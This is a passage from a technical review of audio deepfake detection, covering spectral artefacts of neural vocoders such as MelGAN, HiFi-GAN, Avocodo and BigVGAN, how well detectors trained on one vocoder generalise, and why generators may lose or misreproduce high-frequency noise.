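### Small shifts in the spectral centroid

WaveFake includes one measure that shows the direction of the difference between generated and original clips, the average spectral centroid. Frank and Schönherr calculated it as 2,367.79 Hz for the original recordings. It was about 55 Hz higher for WaveGlow's copies, 47 Hz higher for MelGAN's and 19 Hz lower for Parallel WaveGAN's. Four of the seven vocoders had a higher centroid than the originals, and three had a lower one.

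Even this count is slightly uncertain, because the published table gives exactly the same value for MelGAN and Multi-band MelGAN. Two different networks are unlikely to match exactly, so this may be a copying error. Without Multi-band MelGAN, the vocoders split three to three.

A rough calculation shows how small the shifts are. Suppose the average frequency, weighted by magnitude, is 1,200 Hz below 4 kHz and 6,500 Hz above it. If the high band holds a share p of the total magnitude, the centroid is

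C = (1 − p) · 1,200 + p · 6,500

The original's centroid of about 2,368 Hz gives a p of 22%. One can then calculate how much louder or quieter the whole high band would have to be to move the centroid by a given amount, with everything below 4 kHz unchanged.

| | Shift of the centroid | Equivalent change in the high band |
|---|---|---|
| WaveGlow | +55 Hz | +0.5 dB |
| MelGAN | +47 Hz | +0.4 dB |
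| Parallel WaveGAN | −19 Hz | −0.2 dB |
| Imaginary vocoder with a uniform deficit | −284 Hz | −3 dB |

The exact decibel values depend on the two assumed frequencies, and averaging the centroid frame by frame would give pauses more influence than this simple model does. Still, a uniform 3 dB deficit would have moved the centroid about five times as far as WaveGlow did, and in the opposite direction.

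Other errors could still mask a deficit, since a loss of bass or added tones above 2.4 kHz, such as MelGAN's spikes, would raise the centroid. A deficit confined to the faintest frequencies, near 11 kHz, would barely affect the centroid. The table is therefore good evidence against a large deficit across the whole high band in these copies, but weak evidence about any narrow part of it.

### Detectors trained on one vocoder

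Frank and Schönherr also provided two kinds of baseline detector. The simpler one used linear-frequency cepstral coefficients and a Gaussian mixture model, which describes how often different feature values occur by adding up many bell-shaped curves. One such model learns the features of genuine speech and another those of fakes. The score of a clip with features x is

s(x) = log p(x | fake) − log p(x | genuine)

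A positive score means the features are more typical of the fakes. The other detector, RawNet2, is a neural network that works directly on the waveform.

When the researchers trained both detectors on genuine clips and copies from Full-band MelGAN, then tested them on all the vocoders, the Gaussian mixture had an average EER of 6.2%, compared with 36.3% for RawNet2. Training RawNet2 on a different vocoder lowered its average to 25.8% at best. But when the training data included every vocoder except one, RawNet2 reached 4.0% and the Gaussian mixture 5.8%. This suggests that RawNet2 could learn useful traces, but that what it learned from one vocoder's copies transferred poorly to the others.

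That result is awkward for the idea of a common deficit. If all seven vocoders made the high band too quiet in the same way, a detector that had learned this from one of them should recognise the others. Gasenzer trained a separate network on each vocoder and tested it on all seven. These are the EERs for three of the networks, using one of the wavelets in the thesis:

| Trained on | MelGAN | MelGAN Large | Multi-band MelGAN | Full-band MelGAN | HiFi-GAN | WaveGlow | Parallel WaveGAN |
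|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MelGAN | 0.0% | 45.7% | 50.1% | 51.3% | 49.6% | 47.1% | 53.1% |
| Full-band MelGAN | 43.9% | 45.8% | 21.5% | 2.9% | 21.5% | 28.1% | 23.0% |
| HiFi-GAN | 47.7% | 45.1% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 1.2% | 14.0% | 11.3% |

The network trained on MelGAN recognised MelGAN perfectly but performed close to chance on everything else, even the larger version of the same vocoder. It may have learned only MelGAN's spikes, so its failure does not rule out a small deficit common to all seven. The network trained on HiFi-GAN did much better on WaveGlow and Parallel WaveGAN. Those two vocoders shifted the centroid in opposite directions, so whatever they share with HiFi-GAN is probably not a simple change in level.

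Later detectors found traces that generalize to more vocoders. Gasenzer and Wolter trained a small network on spectral features from Full-band MelGAN alone, then tested it on the other WaveFake vocoders and on newer ones they had added. Its average EER was 2.5% in the best run, compared with 14.5% for the Gaussian mixture on the same extended data. RawNet2's poor results were therefore not due to a general limit of neural networks.

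### Which frequencies the detectors used

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a detector's decision. One of them, integrated gradients, changes a neutral input, such as silence, step by step into the actual clip. At each step it measures how sensitive the detector's score is to each input value, then it adds up the results.

Frank and Schönherr made attribution maps for their detectors, which Gasenzer summarises as showing that high-frequency artefacts had a stronger influence. Gasenzer got a similar result in the thesis, using 5,056 fake clips per network. Frequencies between 8 and 10 kHz contributed most, with another peak around 5.7 kHz, while those between 1 and 2 kHz contributed very little. Gasenzer suspected that the 5.7 kHz peak came partly from the choice of wavelet.

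A strong contribution at 9 kHz could mean that the fake was too quiet there, too loud or wrongly textured, and the detector may not need those frequencies. When Gasenzer resampled the audio to 16 kHz, which removes everything above 8 kHz, a small network still had an EER of at most 6.5% on copies from the vocoder used in its training. The range with the largest contributions therefore helped detection but was not necessary, at least for vocoders used in training.

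### Differences in 200 Hz bands

*A Frequency Bin Analysis of Distinctive Ranges Between Human and Deepfake* (2024), from the University of West London, used WaveFake to locate the differences more precisely. The researchers resampled the English clips to 16 kHz and divided their spectrograms into 40 bands of 200 Hz. In each band, they calculated the root-mean-square difference between each generated clip and its original.

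For all seven vocoders, the differences between generated and original clips were small below about 3 kHz, especially around 2 kHz, and grew at higher frequencies. In an example from WaveGlow, the pitch and the lowest resonances of the voice looked accurate, but the higher resonances were blurred. WaveFake attributes this to the coarse upper bands of the mel spectrogram.

This measure has no sign, so the pattern fits a deficit, a surplus or a change in texture. It would also appear, to some extent, in a copy with no audible or average error at all. Suppose a vocoder reproduces hiss at exactly the right level. The random fluctuations in the copy will still differ from those in the original. For ideal noise, the level of a single point in a spectrogram varies with a standard deviation of about 5.6 dB, so two independent versions of the same hiss have a root-mean-square difference of

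5.6 · √2 ≈ 7.9 dB

although their average levels are identical. The harmonics of a vowel, by contrast, are regular enough for a vocoder to reproduce closely. Because noise makes up a larger share of speech at high frequencies, the point-by-point difference should grow with frequency even if the vocoder makes no systematic mistake. A mean log spectrum avoids this problem, because the random differences average out.

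The researchers next tested whether the pattern could improve a detector on the ASVspoof 2019 data. They multiplied the sound in each band by a gain proportional to the difference measured in WaveFake:

gᵢ = 40 · Rᵢ / (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₄₀)

Rᵢ is the average difference in band i. A band whose Rᵢ is twice the average gets a gain of 2, which raises its level by 6 dB, and a band whose Rᵢ is half the average is lowered by 6 dB. A second version squared the gains, so the same bands changed by 12 dB. A third version removed every band with a gain below 1, leaving only the frequencies above about 3.2 kHz. The detector was a neural network that took spectrograms as input.

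| Audio given to the detector | EER |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.33% |
| With gains | 9.92% |
| With squared gains | 8.81% |
| Only above 3.2 kHz | 18.75% |

Emphasising the high band helped modestly, but discarding the low frequencies nearly doubled the error rate. Detection from the high band alone was still far better than chance. Even the best version did slightly worse than the contest's standard baseline, a Gaussian mixture with linear-frequency coefficients, which had an EER of 8.09%.

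The improvement does not necessarily come from a fault in the fakes' high-band level. The filter changed genuine and fake clips equally, so it added no information. If the network received magnitudes on a linear scale, the values for the upper frequencies were tiny compared with those for the lower ones, and amplifying them may just have made existing detail easier to learn.

It is also unclear how much the experiment reveals about neural vocoders. ASVspoof 2019 used older signal-processing methods as well as neural vocoders, and its test data include attacks that join or filter recordings of real people. The paper, however, describes all the unfamiliar attacks in the contest as the output of neural vocoders working from mel spectrograms. Some of the gain may therefore come from traces unrelated to the vocoders in WaveFake.

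### What copy synthesis controls

Each generated clip in WaveFake shares its original's speaker, words and recording conditions, so these can't explain a difference between their spectra. With 13,100 pairs, even a small average difference can stand out from random variation.

The method also allows a fair comparison between vocoders. *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (2023) describes a related dataset, LibriVoc, in which every vocoder receives the same mel spectrogram, so researchers can attribute any trace found in only one set of copies to its vocoder. LibriVoc also covers a wider range of designs than WaveFake. The paper counts six vocoder types in WaveFake, five of them GANs, with the two sizes of MelGAN counted as one type.

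Copied speech has also helped detectors recognize the output of complete speech generators. *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created* (2022) proposed training detectors on vocoder copies, which are much easier to make than the output of many full systems. Wang and Yamagishi (2023), in *Can large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure*, scaled this up to more than 9,000 hours. They used the copies to continue training a large speech model, and detectors built on its features improved overall across several test sets. This suggests that at least some vocoder traces survive in ordinary synthetic speech, but it does not identify those traces or show that they include a high-frequency deficit.

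### What it leaves untested

Copy synthesis cannot test the explanation that generators neglect noise when they learn a voice, because the real recording's spectrogram already contains the noise level in each mel band. The vocoder only has to generate new hiss at that level. In a text-to-speech system, the acoustic model has to predict the noise level, usually from text that contains no information about the microphone or the room.

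If an acoustic model always produced pauses that were 10 dB too quiet at high frequencies, a perfect vocoder would reproduce that deficit in the finished speech. Copies made with the same vocoder would not have it. A normal high band in WaveFake's copies is therefore compatible with a deficit in full text-to-speech. A deficit in the copies would also be poor evidence that an acoustic model had failed to reproduce the noise.

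Frequencies above the mel spectrogram's upper limit are a partial exception, because the vocoder has to infer the noise there. But the vocoders that made the English copies were trained on LJSpeech itself, with the same speaker, microphone and room, so they should infer that noise unusually well. This would be harder with a noisy telephone call or an unfamiliar microphone.

*ShiftySpeech* (2025) criticises WaveFake for relying mainly on GAN vocoders and clean speech from very few speakers, and considers it less suitable for testing detectors. The spectral results also cover only a handful of vocoders reproducing one English voice and one Japanese voice under good conditions, so they can't establish how much high-frequency energy synthetic speech has in general.

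The 16,285 sentences from the full text-to-speech system are the best part of WaveFake for testing the noise explanation, because that system had to generate its own spectrograms. These clips have no originals to subtract, but one could compare their pauses with pauses in LJSpeech, which would avoid most of the effect of different words. If the synthetic pauses were quieter above 4 kHz but pauses in copies made by the same vocoder were not, the loss would have to arise before the vocoder.

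## 2022 and 2023: vocoders built to remove the artefacts

Vocoder developers wanted to remove high-frequency artefacts because listeners can hear some of them as a metallic or noisy edge on the voice. UnivNet, Avocodo and BigVGAN, from 2021 and 2022, changed the training or design of GAN vocoders to remove these artefacts, but none of them tested whether detectors still recognised the output. Gasenzer and Wolter tested this for Avocodo and BigVGAN, using detectors trained on an older vocoder. BigVGAN's speech still contained a trace, but detectors using ordinary Fourier spectrograms mostly missed it.

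### UnivNet and missing texture

Many vocoders of the time received no input above 8 kHz. Jang, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *UnivNet*, wanted to supply the whole range up to 12 kHz, but in some vocoders this led to over-smoothed output. The usual training penalties help to explain why. One of them, which UnivNet also uses, compares the logarithms of the real and generated magnitudes, s and ŝ, over all S points of a spectrogram:

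L = (1/S) · Σ |log s − log ŝ|

A logarithmic penalty like this works well against a deficit, even in a faint band, but it favours smooth output because a vocoder can't predict the random fluctuations of hiss.

UnivNet therefore adds a discriminator that works on spectrograms. The discriminator learns what real spectrograms look like in general, rather than comparing each copy with its original point by point. Since real hiss is never smooth, a smooth copy is easy to reject. The discriminator receives three spectrograms of each clip, with windows of 10, 25 and 50 milliseconds. The shortest window shows rapid changes, while the longest separates frequencies only about 20 Hz apart. The spectrograms use a linear frequency scale, so two thirds of their bins lie above 4 kHz, compared with about a third of the bands in a mel spectrogram of the same range.

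Jang and colleagues trained UnivNet on recordings of 904 speakers, then removed one component at a time. Listeners rated the speech from 1 to 5. Real recordings scored 4.16, a small version of UnivNet 3.92, and the same version without the spectrogram discriminator 3.38. Without that discriminator, the speech sounded metallic and its spectrograms were blurred, most of all in the high band. Removing instead the discriminator that checks the waveform for repeating patterns lowered the score even more, to 3.15, so high-band texture was only part of the problem.

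In the same study, Parallel WaveGAN had a lower root-mean-square spectral error than HiFi-GAN (0.357 against 0.423), even though its speech was over-smoothed and listeners rated it lower (3.07 against 3.89). Blurring keeps squared errors small, so a fake with missing texture can look closer to real speech by this measure than a better-sounding one.

### Avocodo and mirrored frequencies

Bak, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed *Avocodo* to reduce the tones and mirrored copies that upsampling adds. Because low frequencies matter most to listeners, the discriminators in GAN vocoders often judged the waveform at a reduced sampling rate. Bak and colleagues found that this gave the high band less weight and also distorted the lower frequencies.

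HiFi-GAN lowers the sampling rate of the speech its discriminator receives, partly by keeping only every second or third sample, or fewer, without filtering the sound first. Keeping every eighth sample of a 22,050 Hz recording leaves about 2,756 samples per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 1,378 Hz. A component at 3,000 Hz then reappears at 244 Hz, an effect known as aliasing. The discriminator therefore evaluates a distorted version of the speech and gives the generator poor feedback.

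Avocodo keeps HiFi-GAN's generator almost unchanged and replaces the discriminators. One of the new discriminators scores the finished waveform together with intermediate outputs at a quarter and half of the final sampling rate. It compares them with properly filtered versions of the real recording. This penalises the generator for a tone or mirrored copy in an intermediate output before later layers can spread it to higher frequencies.

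The other new discriminator splits the waveform into 16 bands, each 689 Hz wide. Three parts of it examine the ranges up to 4.1, 7.6 and 11 kHz, and a fourth examines relationships between 64 narrower bands.

On LJSpeech, Bak and colleagues measured the log-spectral distance, roughly the root-mean-square difference between the decibel levels of a copy and its original. Between 5.5 and 11 kHz, the distance was 9.13 for Avocodo and 9.72 for HiFi-GAN. Below 5.5 kHz, the gap between the two vocoders was smaller, with 6.90 for Avocodo and 7.05 for HiFi-GAN.

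A 6% improvement in the high band sounds slight, but much of that distance is unavoidable. Two independent samples of the same ideal hiss already differ by about 7.9 dB. If the high band were pure hiss, the distances were in decibels and the other errors were independent of these fluctuations, the avoidable part would be

HiFi-GAN: √(9.72² − 7.9²) ≈ 5.7 dB

Avocodo: √(9.13² − 7.9²) ≈ 4.6 dB

That is a reduction of about a fifth, though the real figure is uncertain because speech above 5.5 kHz is not pure hiss. The distance has no sign, so it can't show whether the synthetic speech has too little high-frequency energy or too much. Listeners slightly preferred Avocodo to HiFi-GAN, rating them 4.26 and 4.15, and rated the real recordings 4.36.

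In the published example, mirrored copies of low frequencies remained in HiFi-GAN's finished speech but not in Avocodo's. However, Avocodo still has the layers that create them and depends on training to suppress them. *Wavehax* (2024) cautions that this kind of suppression may not hold for unfamiliar data, particularly voices at pitches absent from the training recordings.

### BigVGAN and folded harmonics

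Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *BigVGAN*, changed the generator itself. They wanted one vocoder that could handle unfamiliar speakers, noisy rooms and even music. Between its layers, a neural network applies a nonlinear function called an activation. BigVGAN uses one called Snake:

f(x) = x + (1/α) · sin²(αx)

The network learns a separate α for each internal channel. The repeating ripple in this function makes it easier to generate periodic waves, such as the harmonics of a voice.

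Like other nonlinear functions, Snake also creates new frequencies. A 3,000 Hz tone gains components at 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 Hz and so on. If the layer runs at 11,025 samples per second, it cannot represent frequencies above 5,512.5 Hz, so the 6,000 Hz component folds back to 5,025 Hz, where the voice has no harmonic.

BigVGAN reduces this aliasing by doubling the sampling rate before each activation. A low-pass filter then removes most of what lies above the original limit, and the rate returns to its original value. In the example, the 6,000 Hz component now fits below the temporary limit of 11,025 Hz, so the filter can remove it. The filter also suppresses the 12,000 Hz component, which folds to 10,050 Hz. The 18,000 Hz component folds to 4,050 Hz, which is below the original limit, so it remains, though it is normally much weaker.

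Lee and colleagues tested the changes one by one on speech from people who were not in the training data. Their spectral distance measure compares copies with originals at several resolutions, and lower values mean a closer match.

| Version | Spectral distance |
|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | 0.977 |
| With spectrogram discriminator | 0.905 |
| With Snake as well | 0.884 |
| With low-pass filters as well (small BigVGAN) | 0.857 |
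| With eight times as many parameters (large BigVGAN) | 0.780 |

The larger network and the discriminator borrowed from UnivNet each reduced the distance more than Snake and its filters did together. The distance covers the whole spectrum, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the high band. Listeners who heard ordinary speech without the original for comparison rated HiFi-GAN and large BigVGAN almost equally, at 4.08 and 4.11. The differences were clearer with music, where Lee and colleagues report that the older vocoders failed to generate sound outside a limited frequency range.

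BigVGAN also kept the transposed convolutions, the upsampling layers that can add evenly spaced tones. Lee and colleagues tried replacing them with filtered upsampling and with nearest-neighbour interpolation, but training collapsed early both times. The filters around Snake limit folded harmonics but do not remove the source of the tones. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) still described folded and mirrored frequencies as a limitation of such vocoders and replaced the transposed convolutions with ordinary resampling.

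### What remained in the average spectra

To see whether these changes had removed the traces, Gasenzer and Wolter resynthesised all 13,100 LJSpeech recordings with Avocodo and with both sizes of BigVGAN. They published the resulting 39,300 clips as *WaveFake-Extension* (2024).

The clips may not represent either vocoder as its developers tested it. Avocodo had no published weights, so Gasenzer and Wolter trained it for about 560,000 steps. Its developers had trained it for 3 million, so the copies may contain artefacts that longer training would have removed. NVIDIA, which developed BigVGAN with Seoul National University, had released two BigVGAN models at LJSpeech's sampling rate. Both had LJSpeech in their training data and took input only for frequencies up to 8 kHz. If Gasenzer and Wolter used these models, as the sampling rate suggests, BigVGAN was copying a voice from its training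 data but had to infer everything between 8 and 11 kHz.

They then compared average spectra, as they did for the original WaveFake vocoders. Besides the Fourier transform they used wavelet packets, which split a signal repeatedly into a low and a high half. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, uses sums and differences of neighbouring samples:

low(n) = [x(2n) + x(2n + 1)] / √2

high(n) = [x(2n) − x(2n + 1)] / √2

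Neighbouring samples of a slow wave are nearly equal, so most of its energy goes into the low half, while most of the energy of a rapidly alternating wave goes into the high half. The ordinary wavelet transform splits only the low half again, but wavelet packets split both halves, which gives equally wide bands across the whole spectrum. After 14 rounds of splitting there are 16,384 bands, each nominally 0.67 Hz wide, although the Haar wavelet lets a lot of energy leak between them.

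BigVGAN's spikes were smaller than MelGAN's but still visible, as expected from a vocoder that kept its transposed convolutions. The difference between its spectrum and that of real speech grew at higher frequencies. The Fourier averages also showed spikes for Avocodo. Such peaks still appear in speech from CosyVoice2, a newer generator. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) reports narrow ones near 6 and 10 kHz in 200 recordings.

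### More energy, not less

Gasenzer and Wolter's wavelet plot shows no deficit for the generators as a group. It subtracts the average of all the generators from the average of the real speech in LJSpeech. The difference runs from about −1.5 to 0, so the fakes had as much energy as the real speech or more. In the corresponding Fourier plot, the difference takes both positive and negative values.

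The table shows how the individual vocoders differ. It reverses the subtraction, so a positive number means more energy in the fake, and converts the plotted values to decibels. The conversion assumes that the plots use natural logarithms, as the detectors' input does. The ranges are approximate readings from the plots and cover the whole spectrum, not only the high band.

| Generator | Fake minus real |
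|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN | −3 to 0 dB |
| Full-band MelGAN | −2 to +1 dB |
| WaveGlow | −2 to +5 dB |
| HiFi-GAN | −2 to +7 dB |
| Avocodo | +2 to +5 dB |
| Large BigVGAN | −3 to +5 dB |
| All generators together | 0 to +13 dB |

One caption contradicts this reading. It describes HiFi-GAN's values as smaller than those of real speech, although the plot titled "LJSpeech hifiGAN" is mostly negative. The caption is probably wrong, because the signs in the table agree with the original WaveFake measurements, in which WaveGlow's spectral centroid was higher than that of real speech and Parallel WaveGAN's was lower.

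These numbers don't establish a general surplus in the high band either. Spikes from MelGAN and its relatives probably account for the largest values in the combined average. Avocodo has more energy at every frequency, so its clips may simply be louder. Gasenzer and Wolter averaged the magnitudes before taking logarithms, so the plots would hardly show pauses that are too clean. Parallel WaveGAN, one of the older designs, is the only vocoder in the table that has a deficit without a surplus elsewhere.

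### Detectors trained on an older vocoder

Gasenzer and Wolter trained every detector on genuine clips and copies made only by Full-band MelGAN. Besides their own small network, they tested a larger convolutional network and a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of a spectrogram to one another. Each network received either Fourier magnitudes or wavelet packets, both with 256 frequency bands. The wavelet was sym5, whose ten-sample filters separate frequencies better than the Haar wavelet's. The table gives average EERs over five training runs, except for the Gaussian mixture with cepstral coefficients, which has a single figure per test set.

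| Detector | Input | Original WaveFake | Avocodo | Large BigVGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Fourier | 9.9% | 9.6% | 36.5% |
| Small network | sym5 wavelet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| Larger network | Fourier | 1.9% | 0.6% | 38.2% |
| Larger network | sym5 wavelet | 8.5% | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Transformer | Fourier | 1.8% | 2.1% | 42.4% |
| Transformer | sym5 wavelet | 8.1% | 2.8% | 13.9% |
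| Gaussian mixture | Cepstral | 6.2% | 31.6% | 43.2% |

The transformer with Fourier input had the lowest error rate on the original WaveFake data but performed close to chance on BigVGAN, so good results on one generation of vocoders did not predict good results on the next. With wavelet input, the same transformer did worse on the older fakes but far better on BigVGAN, so BigVGAN's speech contained a trace that a detector could learn from Full-band MelGAN.

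The neural detectors caught Avocodo more easily, perhaps because it shares its generator with HiFi-GAN. BigVGAN has new activations and filters, but it is also much larger and probably had different training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Results for the small BigVGAN, which is the same size as HiFi-GAN, would have helped, but the breakdown by vocoder covers only the large one.

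The 9.7% for sym5 is probably somewhat optimistic. Gasenzer and Wolter tried many wavelets, and sym5 stands out partly because it did well on the test data. Across the eight wavelets they tested separately on BigVGAN with the small network, the average EER ranged from 9.7% to 22.6%. Even the worst was well below the 36.5% for Fourier input, so the advantage does not depend on picking the best wavelet.

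The reason wavelets transferred better remains unclear. During a steady tone, the magnitude of a Fourier bin stays nearly constant, while a wavelet packet value rises and falls with the wave. Wavelet packets therefore keep some information about phase, which a vocoder has to generate. But when Gasenzer and Wolter also gave the small network the sign of each value, which adds more phase information, its average EER on the whole extended dataset rose from 6.9% to 20.3%.

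They used integrated gradients to find which frequencies mattered, averaging over 2,500 genuine and 2,500 fake clips. Every part of the spectrum contributed, but frequencies above 4 kHz contributed more, with both kinds of input. The fake clips came from the whole extended dataset, so this doesn't prove that the high band exposed BigVGAN.

The poor results with Fourier input may arise because BigVGAN's speech differs from the training data, not because it is harder to detect. *Harder or Different?* used ASVspoof data to split the gap in detection performance between familiar and unfamiliar fakes into a part due to greater difficulty and a part due to difference from the training data. The part due to difficulty was practically negligible. A Fourier detector trained on BigVGAN's own output might therefore have recognised it easily, but Gasenzer and Wolter did not train one.

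## 2023 and 2024: the explanation from noise that generators ignore

Salvi and colleagues (2024) give the best-known reason to expect a high-frequency deficit. They argue that speech generators learn to replicate a target speaker's voice and may neglect the rest of the recording, including its background noise and high frequencies. Copy synthesis can't test this because the vocoder gets the noise level from the real recording's spectrogram.

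Salvi and colleagues only suggest that the overlooked high band may contain artefacts. It could be too quiet, or it could contain the wrong kind of noise. There is a simple mathematical argument for a deficit, but it works well for one way of training a network and much less well for the methods that most speech generators use.

### Two measurements with opposite signs

Ahmad, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) give a similar explanation in *Classical Machine Learning Baselines for Deepfake Audio Detection on the Fake-or-Real Dataset*. They analysed about 31,000 two-second clips, half of them synthetic, and found that the real clips tended to have a higher spectral centroid and a wider spread of frequencies. They attribute this to "s"-like sounds, bursts of air in consonants, and microphone noise that synthetic voices lack.

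They did not test that explanation or measure pauses and consonants separately. The real clips came from several speech collections and the fakes from text-to-speech systems, so the speakers, sentences and equipment also differed.

A second version of the dataset contains the clips played aloud in a room and recorded again at 16 kHz, which adds the same kind of room and microphone noise to real and fake clips. That should shrink any difference caused by the original microphone noise, but the real clips still tended to have higher centroids. This hints that weak consonants in the fakes contribute to the difference, since their effect would survive re-recording more easily than that of a missing noise floor. The original noise could still explain the result if it was loud enough to stand out above the new noise.

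An older study, *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* (2016), found the opposite of a high-frequency deficit. It compared average power spectra for human speech and five spoofing attacks in the ASVspoof 2015 training data, using 2,525 clips of each. The fakes had less power than human speech below 4 kHz and more above it, especially those from two statistical synthesizers. All five attacks predate WaveNet, so the result is weak evidence about neural generators. The study also averaged power rather than decibels, so pauses with too little noise would hardly have affected its curves.

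### Why squared error removes noise

Suppose a network has to produce a recording x = s + n from some input. Here s is the part that the input determines, and n is noise that averages zero and is independent of the input. If training minimises the squared error of the waveform, the expected error of an output y is

E|y − x|² = |y − s|² + E|n|²

The cross term disappears because n averages to zero. The network can't change the last term, so its best output is y = s, the speech without the noise.

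Engineers use this effect on purpose. In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) trained two networks to clean up photographs, one with clean targets and the other with targets that had random noise added. The first scored 31.63 dB on a standard measure of image quality and the second 31.61 dB, so the second had learned to produce clean pictures without being trained on any.

For a speech generator, the resulting deficit depends on the ratio of noise power N to speech power S:

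loss in dB = 10 · log₁₀(1 + N/S)

If a recording contains hiss with a power of 3 at every frequency, removing the hiss lowers the level by only 0.13 dB at 1 kHz, where the speech has a power of 100, but by 6 dB at 7 kHz, where the speech has a power of 1. A network that omits noise equally at all frequencies would produce a deficit mainly in the high band because speech is weak there.

The effect should be largest in pauses, where the network would output silence at every frequency. It should be smaller in recordings with less noise. If the hiss in this example were 30 dB weaker, as it might be in a good studio, the loss at 7 kHz would be about 0.01 dB.

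However, squared error also weakens speech itself wherever the network can't predict the exact waveform. Nippert (2025), in *Arabic TTS with FastPitch*, derives this one frequency bin at a time. Let S be the real value in a bin, Ŝ the network's output and Δφ the phase error between them. The squared error is

|Ŝ|² + |S|² − 2 · |Ŝ| · |S| · cos Δφ

If the phase error is completely random, the cosine averages zero and the error is smallest when |Ŝ| is zero. The network therefore sets the bin to zero, even if it can predict exactly how loud the sound should be. Nippert notes that this typically affects high frequencies.

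One reason high frequencies come out too quiet is that the same timing error is a larger part of a short wave than of a long one. If the network's timing errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 microseconds, the best output would be 0.07 dB too quiet at 1 kHz and 3.4 dB too quiet at 7 kHz. This would happen even in a recording with no background noise, so a real deficit would not prove that a generator had ignored the noise.

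### Hiss in a spectrogram

The argument changes for most acoustic models because they predict a spectrogram rather than a waveform. Hiss averages to zero as a waveform because the air pressure rises as much as it falls, but its power is always positive. A network that minimised the squared error of the power would output the average power, including the noise's power, leaving no high-frequency deficit.

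Networks usually predict logarithms of the energy. A network trained with squared error predicts the mean of the logarithms, and one trained with absolute error predicts the median. For a single frequency bin of ideal hiss, the mean of the logarithms is 2.5 dB below the average power, and the median is 1.6 dB below it.

Whether this counts as a deficit depends on the measure. In a mean log spectrum, real hiss also measures 2.5 dB below its average power. The smooth output of a generator trained with squared error on log spectra would match that level exactly, while the output of one trained with absolute error would appear 0.9 dB too loud.

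Mel spectrograms reduce these biases further, because summing several bins evens out the fluctuations. If a mel band covers ten independent bins of equal strength, the level falls by only about 0.2 dB with squared error and 0.15 dB with absolute error. The upper mel bands cover the most bins, so the effect is smallest there.

Differences between recordings could matter much more. Suppose the hiss in some frequency band is at 20 dB in 60% of the training recordings and at 40 dB in the rest, and the text doesn't indicate which. A network trained with absolute error would output the majority's level, 20 dB, and one trained with squared error would output 28 dB. The real recordings average 28 dB if one averages decibels and 36 dB if one averages energies. The first network therefore has a deficit of 8 or 16 dB, and the second a deficit of 0 or 8 dB.

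This is the most convincing version of the ignored-noise explanation for text-to-speech, but it depends on training recordings having different noise levels that the network can't distinguish. It would apply less to a system trained on one speaker in one studio.

### Generators that draw samples

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes two ways a system can handle a text that has many valid readings. It can learn an average reading, or it can pick one at random from the range it has learned. King's example is the sentence "I like apples". A speaker might stress any one of the three words, but nobody would say the average of those three readings.

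The same applies to hiss, since many hiss waveforms average out to silence while a random sample still sounds like hiss. Several training methods teach a network to produce realistic samples rather than averages. Likelihood training, which WaveNet uses, teaches a network how probable each possible next value is. Diffusion and flow models learn to turn random noise into plausible speech, and adversarial training rewards realistic output. A network that learned its training data perfectly by any of these methods would also reproduce the background noise, at the right level and with the right texture.

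In *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech*, Ren, Tan and colleagues (2022) compared some of these methods using the LJSpeech recordings. They measured how sharply neighbouring points in a mel spectrogram differ, so a higher value means more fine detail.

| Mel spectrogram | Fine detail |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.367 |
| Absolute error | 0.072 |
| Flow model | 0.310 |
| Adversarial training | 0.326 |

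With absolute error, about four fifths of the detail disappeared, while the other two methods kept most of it. This measures missing texture, not whether the level was right.

A loss that compares only spectrograms can also fail to produce proper samples. Gritsenko, Salimans and colleagues (2020), in *A Spectral Energy Distance for Parallel Speech Synthesis*, generated two outputs, y and y′, from the same input and minimised

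2 · d(x, y) − d(y, y′)

where d is a distance between spectrograms and x is the real recording. The first term pulls the outputs towards the recording, and the second pushes them apart, which keeps the network from settling on one compromise. Without the second term, the speech sounded metallic and its average listener rating fell from 4.03 to 3.00 out of 5.

The line between averaging and sampling is not always clear. MelGAN uses adversarial training but receives no random input, because adding one made little audible difference (*MelGAN*, 2019). It therefore always generates the same hiss from the same spectrogram. That hiss isn't a random sample, though it can still sound natural and have the right level.

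### Tests on missing high frequencies

Bandwidth extension, which restores the upper frequencies of speech that has lost them, tests the training objective more directly. In *Analysing Diffusion-based Generative Approaches versus Discriminative Approaches for Speech Restoration*, Lemercier, Richter and colleagues (2022) trained nearly the same network in two ways. The version trained with squared error simply returned its input, with the upper band still empty, while the version trained with diffusion filled the band. The spectral distance from the original speech was 2.31 before processing, 2.21 after the squared-error version and 1.44 after the diffusion version.

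Both the objective and the way the audio was represented mattered. When Lemercier and colleagues replaced the Fourier transform with learned filters, a version without diffusion reached 1.81. Much of what the networks had to restore was speech rather than background noise, so the experiment supports the general idea that averaging loses high frequencies, but not the specific claim about noise.

Sampling doesn't guarantee the right amount of high-frequency energy either. In tests described in *Towards High-Quality and Efficient Speech Bandwidth Extension* (2024), a diffusion model called UDM+ generated too little of it in unvoiced sounds such as "s", and its speech sounded dull. The paper's own adversarial model restored those sounds better.

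Adversarial training can also produce too much high-frequency energy. Tamiti, Dipto and Barua (2026), in *High Frequency Safeguard and Weighted Objective Scoring Bandwidth Extension*, warn that boosting the high band indiscriminately adds hiss and makes vowels too bright. They added a penalty for frames in which the top quarter of the spectrum holds more than 40% of the energy. According to *SwinDS-BWE* (2026), a discriminator that rewards sharpness can favour this excess. A generator trained with such a discriminator could have a high-frequency surplus instead of a deficit.

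### Generators that reproduce background noise

Some speech generators do learn background noise. *Predicting Expressive Speaking Style From Text In End-To-End Speech Synthesis* (2018) reports an experiment with Google's text-to-speech system Tacotron in which about 10% of the training recordings had audible high-frequency noise. The basic system reproduced the noise in many of the 260 sentences generated for a listening test. Two extended versions, which predicted a speaking style from the text, removed the noise completely.

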